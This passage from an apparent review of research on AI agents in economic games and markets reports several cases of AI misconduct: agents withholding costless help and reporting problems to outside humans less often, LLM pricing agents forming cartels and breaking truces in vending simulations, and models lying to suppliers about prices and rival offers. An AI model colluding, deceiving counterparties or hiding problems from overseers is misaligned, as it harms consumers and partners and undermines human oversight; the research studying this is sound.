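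Results in other games were also mixed. Agents that shared a fishery asked for close to the sustainable amount at every stage, and the stock never collapsed. In a game between two teams, the share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. Agents kept most of the tokens they saved, and they never put more than 1% of their tokens into a pool that would have benefited both teams.

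In another scenario, eight crew members had too little air, and two had to leave for the rest to survive. Enough of them left in time in every run until step 190. At step 200, two of 30 crews drew lots. The draw was not binding, so the outcome again depended on trust. Most of the agents drawn did not leave and nobody took their places, so the air ran out.

Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model alone on the same tasks, so we can't separate the effects of the shared reward from those of any reinforcement learning on these tasks. In the stag hunt, for example, the agents' reasoning grew from about 700 words to 1,100 as they became more cautious. If longer reasoning makes models more cautious, an agent trained alone might have changed in the same way.

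Later versions were helpful within the team, but in two of three oversight scenarios they reported problems to humans outside it less often than earlier versions did. They still almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves.

### Training on an explicit utility

The Avalon reward counted teammates because they worked on the same task. Developers can also train a model on a formula that specifies how it should treat anyone. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues explored fine-tuning language models towards cooperative moral behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* builds on that work but trains the model on worked examples instead of rewards.

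The experiment produced two versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. The rational version learned from solutions that maximise the player's own expected payoff. The moral version learned from solutions that maximise

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if everyone used the same strategy

with κ set to 0.5. The second term expresses Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they would want everyone to follow. It doesn't count the partner's payoff, so it differs from a prosocial weight.

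The moral player gives equal weight to what it actually earns and what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. Suppose it plays a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against a partner who is certain to defect. Cooperating earns 0 but would earn 3 if everyone cooperated, so it scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Defecting earns 1 in both cases, so it scores 1. The moral player therefore cooperates, and its partner exploits it. In the sequential game, it can avoid this by cooperating only with partners who cooperate first.

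Each training example showed the reasoning step by step. In one example for the rational version, the payoffs were 90, 81, 38 and 34. A selfish player that moves second should defect, since 90 is more than 81. When it moves first, it has to consider how its partner will respond. The examples assumed that 28% of partners answer cooperation with cooperation and 11% answer defection with cooperation. These figures were the average of what people in an earlier experiment expected of their partners. Cooperating first is then worth about 47.2 (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34), and defecting first is worth about 43.7 (0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38). The rational answer is therefore to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

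The fine-tuned models then played 18 games, six of each type. In the trust game, the first player can invest tokens, which grow, and the second player either returns some or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between an even and an uneven split.

| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
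| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: return some | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an even split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an uneven split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The second row shows the clearest effect. With only 400 examples, the rational version stopped returning cooperation, while the moral version mostly continued to. Describing the two preferences in GPT-4o's prompt did not produce this difference.

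The rational version still did not reliably maximise its payoff. It always cooperated first, even when the payoffs were 90, 45, 15 and 10. It estimated that its partner would cooperate 50% of the time if it cooperated first and 47% if it defected first. Given these estimates, cooperating first would earn 27.5 on average and defecting first about 50. The paper suggests that the training examples included too many games in which cooperating first was the right answer. The model may have learned to cooperate first instead of calculating which move would earn more.

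### Whether a trained trait carries over

The two fine-tuned versions were trained only on prisoner's dilemmas, so their play in the other games shows how far the training carried over. In the trust game, a player maximizing only its own payoff would return no tokens. The rational version returned tokens less often than the original model, but still did so 55% of the time.

In the least equal ultimatum game, the responder gets 15 if it accepts the uneven split and 10 if it refuses, so a selfish responder should accept. The original GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, but the rational version never did. Training a model to be selfish in one game thus made it refuse a higher payoff in another. The moral version accepted this split only 2% of the time, although Kantian players, as the paper describes them, accept any offer.

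The paper also fitted a utility formula with envy, guilt and moral terms to each model's choices. The original GPT-4o had a guilt weight of 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, so it seemed to avoid being ahead much more than they did. In the moral version, the estimated moral weight, κ, rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target of 0.5. The guilt weight should have been zero in both fine-tuned versions, but it was 0.44 in the moral version and 0.22 in the rational one. Fine-tuning shifted GPT-4o's existing tendencies without replacing them with the new objective.

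Some effects extended beyond games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both versions always judged it moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, as the original model did. But the rational version became less willing to buy a car that minimises total deaths if a family member would be on board, while the moral version's answers stayed the same. The two versions also set different prices in a simulated market. Fine-tuning also made GPT-4o harder to trick into answering harmful requests, although the training examples had no obvious connection to such requests.

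Traits can also spread in harmful ways. Affonso cites work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave in unrelated areas. A developer who trains an agent to bargain harder would therefore also have to check how it behaves in other areas.

Agents trained with Avalon's shared reward learned to help teammates on real tasks but became less willing to rely on each other in a stag hunt. This may be partly because every agent gained from the team's success during training and could read its teammates' reasoning, while in the stag hunt each agent had its own payoff and had to guess what the others would do. An agent could have learned to help when doing so raises its own reward, without learning to care about or trust other agents in general.

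## How well language models follow an objective given in the prompt

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, so they state its objective in the prompt. This adds text to the model's input but does not change its weights. An experimenter can test whether the stated goal works like an objective function by changing only that goal and checking whether the model's choices change to match.

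Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave models an objective in the prompt and had them play dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying itself and another player. The objective was to care only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about the model's own payoff. In one game, the dictator can give both players 400, or take 375 and give the other player 750. A selfish or fairness-minded dictator should choose the first option, and one that wants the largest total should choose the second. Each model played six such games 100 times per objective, and almost always chose the option its objective required.

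The main exceptions came from Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model when told to care only about fairness. In one game, the dictator could either take 200 and give the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. The models did not reliably choose the second option, even though it is perfectly equal. Choosing the unequal split over losing the total of 1,000 may reflect a better interpretation of "fairness" than the one the experimenters used for scoring.

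The first draft, from 2023, used versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. The February 2026 version moves those results to an appendix and adds GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two models above, which are old by now too. The games are also easy, because the model is given every payoff, makes one choice, and has instructions that indicate which numbers to compare. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, describing a preference in GPT-4o's prompt did not have the same effect as fine-tuning.

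### Withholding help that costs nothing

A harder test gives agents a shared goal and many chances to act on it. In the experiment of Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows who has what. Agents can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks as often as they like, at no cost. This gives two possible objectives:

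own payoff = $10,000 × tasks the agent submits

group revenue = sum of all agents' payoffs

The prompt tells every agent to maximise group revenue and cooperate. Sending information raises group revenue and leaves the sender's own payoff unchanged, so this is not a social dilemma. A selfish agent is indifferent to sharing, and any positive prosocial weight makes sharing worthwhile.

Yadav and colleagues call the mismatch between these objectives the instruction-utility gap. They gauge its effect by comparing the agents with a simple script that requests everything it lacks, sends everything others request and submits tasks immediately. A request in one round allows a submission in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks over ten of these two-round cycles, and the script averaged 204.

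An agent may complete fewer tasks than the script because it will not share or because it plays badly. To separate these causes, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total.

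| Model | No automation | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at requesting and submitting. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, which Yadav and colleagues interpret as unwillingness to share. That doesn't fully explain o3-mini's results, because it answered about 95% of requests when nothing was automated. When software made the requests, it asked the listed holders for every missing piece, so some of o3-mini's drop may be due to trouble handling so many requests.

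The evidence of unwillingness is stronger for o3. In 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and gave no advantage to trading.

Three changes helped some models. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the script's. Spelling out the script's three steps in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output, to about 77% of the script's. Hiding public messages, other agents' revenues and the agent's own earlier notes more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

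The bonus changes the agents' payoffs, while the three-step instruction changes only the wording of the prompt. Yadav and colleagues argue that the instruction helps models that lack competence. But GPT-5-mini reached 95% when software answered its requests, so it was already competent. It may have improved because the new prompt included an instruction to send information when asked, which it previously had to work out from the general goal.

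### Maximising one's own energy or the total

In the previous experiment, every agent had the same goal. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) kept the environment fixed and varied whether agents were told to maximise their own energy or the total energy of all agents. Both prompts also described staying active as the agents' primary motivation.

The agents run on five small open models and use energy for every token they generate. Larger models use more energy per token. For example, a model with 4 billion parameters uses 30 units to generate 1,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion uses 45. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units for answering an easy, medium or hard test question, and share the reward if several solve the same one. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some. Each version of the experiment had five runs of 30 rounds.

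| Model (billions of parameters) | Rounds active, own goal | Rounds active, total goal | Energy earned per unit spent, own goal | Energy earned per unit spent, total goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

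Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated. With the group goal, Gemma used 29% of its actions to donate, and three other models used between 3% and 13%. Almost all the donations went to the two largest models. Survival became somewhat more equal, as the gap between the longest- and shortest-lived agents narrowed from about 25 rounds to 20. Part of this change came from Gemma giving away energy and shutting down in two of the five runs.

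The wording clearly changed behaviour, but it did not make the agents good at maximising the group's total energy. A donation only moves energy from one agent to another. It raises the total later if the recipient earns more than it spends, but the two largest models earned less than half a unit for each unit they spent. With the group goal, every agent on average spent more than it earned, which implies that the group ended with less energy than when each agent looked after itself.

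The agents seem to have prioritized the survival of group members over the group's total energy. Hansen and colleagues found that when they stopped deducting extra energy from larger models, donations disappeared because no agents shut down any more. This is more consistent with agents trying to rescue others than with agents trying to share energy equally.

### Models that override a selfish instruction

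Models may also help others when the prompt tells them not to count others' payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this with a problem from the economist Bengt Holmström, in which one agent bears the full cost of its effort but receives only part of the benefit.

The agent can take a task worth 0.35 to itself, or give that up and pay a cost k to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe. Scripted partners ensure that checking always leads to team success, worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a share α of that. Checking therefore raises the agent's own payoff only if

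α > 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.10, the agent needs more than 45% of the benefit. The group always gains from checking, because the cost never exceeds 0.40.

The prompt told models to maximise their own payoff, and all five understood which action did so, answering at least 99.7% of the comprehension questions correctly. They differed in how often they checked when it reduced their payoff:

| Model | Checked at a loss to itself |
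|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% |

Fable 5 typically acknowledged that the selfish action had the higher payoff, then explained that it would not let its partner make an unsafe choice. Malenfant cautions that such explanations do not reveal what caused the choices. Still, arithmetic mistakes cannot explain the differences between the models. Sol and Nemotron followed the stated objective almost completely, while the other three often prioritized preventing harm.

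That priority did not carry over to the full game, where the partner was another language model and checking no longer guaranteed success. Fable 5 checked in only 27% of its decisions there, and about half of its answers did not follow the required format. Whether it helps may depend on how plainly the prompt states the harm.

### Prompts optimised for a score

Developers can also search for a prompt automatically. Malenfant did this for two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, in several games, using a method called GEPA. The model plays a game, reviews its own record and score, and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps the instructions that score best and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

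When the score was the agent's own payoff, the new prompts sometimes made agents more cooperative. In a game where the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's benefit, OLMo went from never coordinating on high effort to doing so 99.5% of the time, and its payoff rose from −0.99 to 1.98. Qwen's prompts never produced this coordination, so the search did not always find a cooperative outcome even when it was profitable.

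In a second set of games, the search used a social score. The table shows welfare, as a percentage of a fixed scale, before and after the search.

| Game | Qwen before | Qwen after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 67% | 92% | 85% | 89% |
| Stag hunt | 53% | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| Public good with a threshold | 73% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Trust game | 94% | 60% | 96% | 60% |

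Welfare rose in three games but fell sharply in the trust game. It fell there even though the share of play that followed the intended policy rose to 100%, from 13% for the original Qwen agents and 42% for the original OLMo agents. Under this policy, investment and repayment depend on the situation. Malenfant distinguishes the scores used in training from the welfare measure applied afterwards, so a prompt can do better on one and worse on the other.

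These results come from changing prompts, but Malenfant separately changed some models' weights with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Training models to imitate scripted examples of checking and warning raised team success from 1% to 65% for SmolLM3-3B but lowered it from 21% to about 1% for Qwen3-4B.

### What the goal leaves open

A reward function has to specify whose payoffs count, but a prompt can leave this out. When Horton and colleagues gave models no goal in the dictator games, Llama 3 70B tended to choose the larger payoff for itself, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the DeepSeek model tended to choose the larger total payoff. Two owners who describe the same game to different models and omit the goal could therefore get agents with different priorities.

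Prompts can also be vague about time. The instruction to maximise total energy included nothing like a discount factor and did not specify whether to do this in every round or at the end. Reviving another agent uses energy now and can bring a benefit only later, so its value depends on how far ahead the donor looks. Stating the period may not be enough, since the trained models that Liu and colleagues tested gave up beneficial cooperation despite an instruction to think long-term.

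Most goals, including an instruction to maximise profit in a simulated business, do not list the acceptable ways to reach them. In the energy experiment, agents with the selfish goal more often avoided a question themselves while advising several others to attempt it, which would make the others split the reward. When Hansen and colleagues let agents use 10 units of energy to sabotage a question, only one agent did so, four times. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage did not directly gain the agent any energy.

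Automatic prompt search can exploit such gaps. In Malenfant's full game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Optimised prompts led Muse Spark 1.1 to avoid that option without checking. This raised team success from 22% to 100%, while checking fell from 51% of decisions to almost none. With the same prompts, success dropped to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, and to zero when it was always the option with the lowest value.

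Malenfant then trained prompts on sets of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, and gave credit for checking only when checking improved the result. Muse learned to check every time, and its teams succeeded in all three versions of the game.

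## Pricing and bargaining agents in markets

When two sellers cooperate, their customers are usually worse off. In the earlier example of two firms that set prices, selfish agents charge 0.67, while agents that give the rival's profit full weight (w = 1) charge 1.00. The higher price raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.11. Buyers pay 0.33 more for each of the 1.00 units they still buy, and lose another 0.06 in value on the 0.33 units they no longer buy. Their total loss of 0.39 is three and a half times the sellers' gain.

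A weight of 1 does harm here because the objective counts the rival but not the buyers. An agent that also gave buyers full weight would charge the cost of production, which is zero in this example, because that price maximizes the combined gains of buyers and sellers.

Sellers with purely selfish objectives may also reach high prices by learning not to undercut each other. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers have no explicit agreement.

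### Collusion between Q-learning agents

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning agents set prices in a repeated market. Each agent chose its price based on the sellers' past prices, and its reward was its own profit. The agents could not communicate.

Later researchers have reused this market many times. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives its settings. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and a seller that charges p sells

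e^((2 − p) / 0.25) / (1 + the sum of this same term over all sellers)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. Researchers measure collusion by the share of the profit gap that the sellers capture:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

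Each seller earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. If both charge 1.80, each earns 0.327, so the index is about 90%.

Calvano and colleagues found that their agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out what kept prices high, they made one agent cut its price and watched the response. The rival cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Here is an invented example of such a response, with profits calculated from the formula above:

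| Period | Price of the seller that cut | Price of its rival | Profit of the seller that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.327 |
| Cut | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.363 |
| Punishment | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.272 |
| Recovery | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 |
| After | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.327 |

The seller gains 0.037 in the period when it undercuts its rival and loses 0.077 over the next two periods, so a patient seller does better by keeping its price up. The punishment ends and cooperation resumes, as with win-stay, lose-shift in the prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues found similar results with more sellers, with sellers that had different costs or demand, and in uncertain markets.

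### Objections and field evidence

Agents that see only their own profits learn slowly. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that they need between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near competitive prices. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than 11 years to get through 100,000 periods. Rivals can also exploit such agents easily.

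A firm could train its agent in a simulation first, but the agent would then meet rivals that had trained elsewhere. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tested this by pairing agents from separate training runs with their learning switched off. Coordination fell by 80%, so most of it depended on the agents having trained together.

The paper also reports five tests for a punishment mechanism in trained Q-learning agents. None found one, which challenges Calvano and colleagues' explanation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high price. The alternative is "spurious" collusion, in which the agents have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. The donation-game agents that kept cooperating because they defected too rarely to learn what defecting was worth made the same kind of mistake.

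The design of the learning rule matters a great deal. Lee cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on whether an agent learns only from the price it charged or also works out what it would have earned at other prices. An agent that works out what other prices would have earned can find a profitable price cut without trying it.

Bichler and colleagues compared seven learning rules in a harsher market, where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. They paired each rule with itself and with every other rule. Of the 21 pairings without a rule called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. UCB gives a bonus to prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB agents kept their prices close to the maximum. These agents learned only from their own profits and did not use the rival's price, so it is hard to see how they could have punished each other's price cuts.

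Buyers pay the same high price whether the collusion is genuine or spurious, but the type of collusion affects how long it is likely to last. A better learner would break up spurious collusion by finding the profitable price cut, but it might also become better at genuine collusion.

Lee cites evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and others found in 2024 that margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this if the software weakened competition between the two stations, rather than just helping each one judge demand. The finding doesn't show how the software might have weakened competition. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have matched them so quickly that cutting no longer attracted customers. Lee also cites work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose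 for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology.

### Language models told to maximise profit

A language model can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits. It also saw the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The prompt did not include the demand formula, any suggestion to collude, or the fact that the rival was a computer.

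Two versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second added that undercutting the competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each, but prices were clearly higher with the first, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was about 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

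The second prompt gave the agents no new information, since when Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt, they also knew that lower prices sell more. The second prompt may have worked by drawing their attention to undercutting. A firm could therefore raise its prices towards the monopoly level with a sentence that looks harmless to its managers and a regulator.

A third prompt told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, impatient sellers should compete harder, but the average price hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that the models ignored the instruction, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit and still has good reason to avoid a price war.

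Reasoning about avoiding price wars does seem to have affected the agents' prices. Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price was 0.039 higher on average, in a market where the monopoly price is about 0.93 above cost. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both replacements also erased some of the agent's other notes, but this alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

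The agents' actual retaliation was mild. With the first prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other agent in the next period. With the second prompt, the response was only about 0.002. An agent that tested larger price cuts might have found that they drew little retaliation. Fish and colleagues also report that their main results hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model, so the high prices were not limited to GPT-4.

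Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that two agents could keep prices high, even when all buyers went to the cheapest seller, if each agent saw the full price history and chose a price every period. Pairs of agents moved towards the competitive price when they saw only a summary and chose probabilities for different prices, which they updated every 25 or 50 periods. The summaries made failed attempts at high prices look like bad choices, so the agents shifted towards lower prices.

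### When the sellers use different models

Competing firms may buy their pricing agents from different AI companies. Lee tested this in a four-seller version of the same market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The agents were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and a small DeepSeek model, all cheap models with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The buyers' index is 1 if buyers do as well as under competition and 0 if they do as badly as under a monopoly.

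| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.94 |

A low collusion index does not always mean competition. The GPT markets had a low index, but their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so buyers and sellers both lost. GPT-5 Nano is also the model that almost never cooperated in Affonso's social dilemmas, so an agent that defects in a prisoner's dilemma will not necessarily undercut its rivals in a market.

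Gemini agents made a similar mistake in four of their 20 runs. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in these runs all four agents stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. By Lee's demand formula, an agent that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. Although the agents had been told to maximise long-run profit, they missed an easy way to raise it and described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that none of them had a reason to leave.

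Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that combined Gemini with either Claude or DeepSeek were more collusive than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, perhaps because Gemini's high opening price led prices to settle at a higher level. The market with one of each model was less collusive than the single-model average. These comparisons are tentative because none of the seven effects of mixing was clearly distinguishable from chance in Lee's main test after he corrected for the number of tests.

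Gemini raised the market's price but earned less than its partners. In markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. These prices gave Gemini a collusion index of 59% and DeepSeek an index of 87%. Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

Gemini could have matched DeepSeek's lower price. But after the first 30 periods, when a rival had newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their price only 22% of the time and Claude agents only 18%. This is too rare to look like the punishment that Calvano and colleagues described. High prices seem to have lasted in these markets mainly because the agents stopped adjusting them.

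Agents that can talk to each other can agree on prices explicitly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents with the same wholesale price each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to divide the market into niches.

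Without the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement is. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under full competition, so the important measure is how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

### The same goal with different conduct

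When a model is prompted only to make money, its methods depend largely on its training. *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, shows how much those methods can differ. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. The prompt instructs it to maximise profits and states that only its final bank balance counts.

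In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, but each gets its own score. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

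Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

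Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion in its reasoning about thirty times and never took part. The other two models in its four Arena games, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, did not collude either. The stated goal can't explain the change, because it was still to make as much money as possible. The different opponents may have played some part, but a difference in training is the likelier explanation, since Opus 5.5 had many opportunities to collude and turned them down.

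Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one game, it cut the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another, it claimed to be paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had clearly made up the number, so these weren't memory errors.

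Whatever made Opus 5.5 refuse cartels therefore did not make it honest in negotiations. Earlier Claude models did not improve steadily in either area. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors, and found no instance of it deceiving anyone. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, and lied to a supplier about a competing offer.

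Fable 5 is also the model that almost always gave up some of its own payoff to protect its partner in Malenfant's experiment. The two tests differ in many ways, but a willingness to cooperate with other agents can help or harm people, depending on who is outside the cooperating group.

Refusing to collude does not seem to have been a serious handicap. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games without colluding. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each played alone ($9,235 against $11,182), but refusing to collude cannot explain that gap because neither model had rivals to collude with.

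### Who gets the better deal

A seller and a buyer also have to divide the gain from each sale. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $30 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. A deal at any price in between creates a total gain of $70, and the price determines how they split it. At $65, each side gains $35, while at $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer $62.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether the choice of agent affects this division. Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, then gave each a $100 budget and a Claude agent. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

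Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences for items with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

All the agents were working for their owners, and Opus, the stronger model, was better at it than Haiku. Nobody had told Opus to be greedier or Haiku to be more generous. Two agents that only maximise their own payoffs may have less reason to divide evenly when one bargains better than the other. In Zheng and colleagues' ultimatum game, the agents were equally matched.

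The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair and each end meant unfair to one side. The average was 4.06 for deals made by Haiku and 4.05 for deals made by Opus. These averages could hide perceived unfairness. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, the ratings of a Haiku user who sold too cheaply and then paid too much could cancel out. But people's rankings of the runs also gave little sign that they noticed the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance.

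Asking for a tougher negotiator made little difference. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also started with higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent did not pay significantly less. An owner with a weak agent therefore could not make up for it by changing the instructions, at least among colleagues trading inexpensive items.

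These results concern payoffs and don't establish which deals were fair. Someone who sees only the price can't tell whether a deal was an even split, because that depends on the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. The $65 bicycle is an even split only if the seller's minimum really was $30. Had the minimum been $5 and the buyer's maximum $71, the even split would have been $38.

The same uncertainty makes lying profitable. Suppose two agents divide 10 tokens by maximising the product of their gains, and neither gets anything without a deal. Each gets 5. If one of them falsely claims that it could get 4 tokens elsewhere, the product becomes (x − 4) × (10 − x), where x is its share. This is highest at x = 7, so the liar gets 7 tokens instead of 5. Opus 5.5's invented quotes had the same effect on its suppliers. A rule for fair division gives a fair result only if the agents are honest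 about their alternatives or can check each other's claims.

Sellers may also learn to exploit weaknesses in buyers' agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learn strategies that exploit biases in AI shopping agents and leave shoppers worse off.

### The law on pricing without an agreement

Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly targets agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that usually involves some contact between firms. In both systems, a firm may watch its rivals' prices and set its own accordingly.

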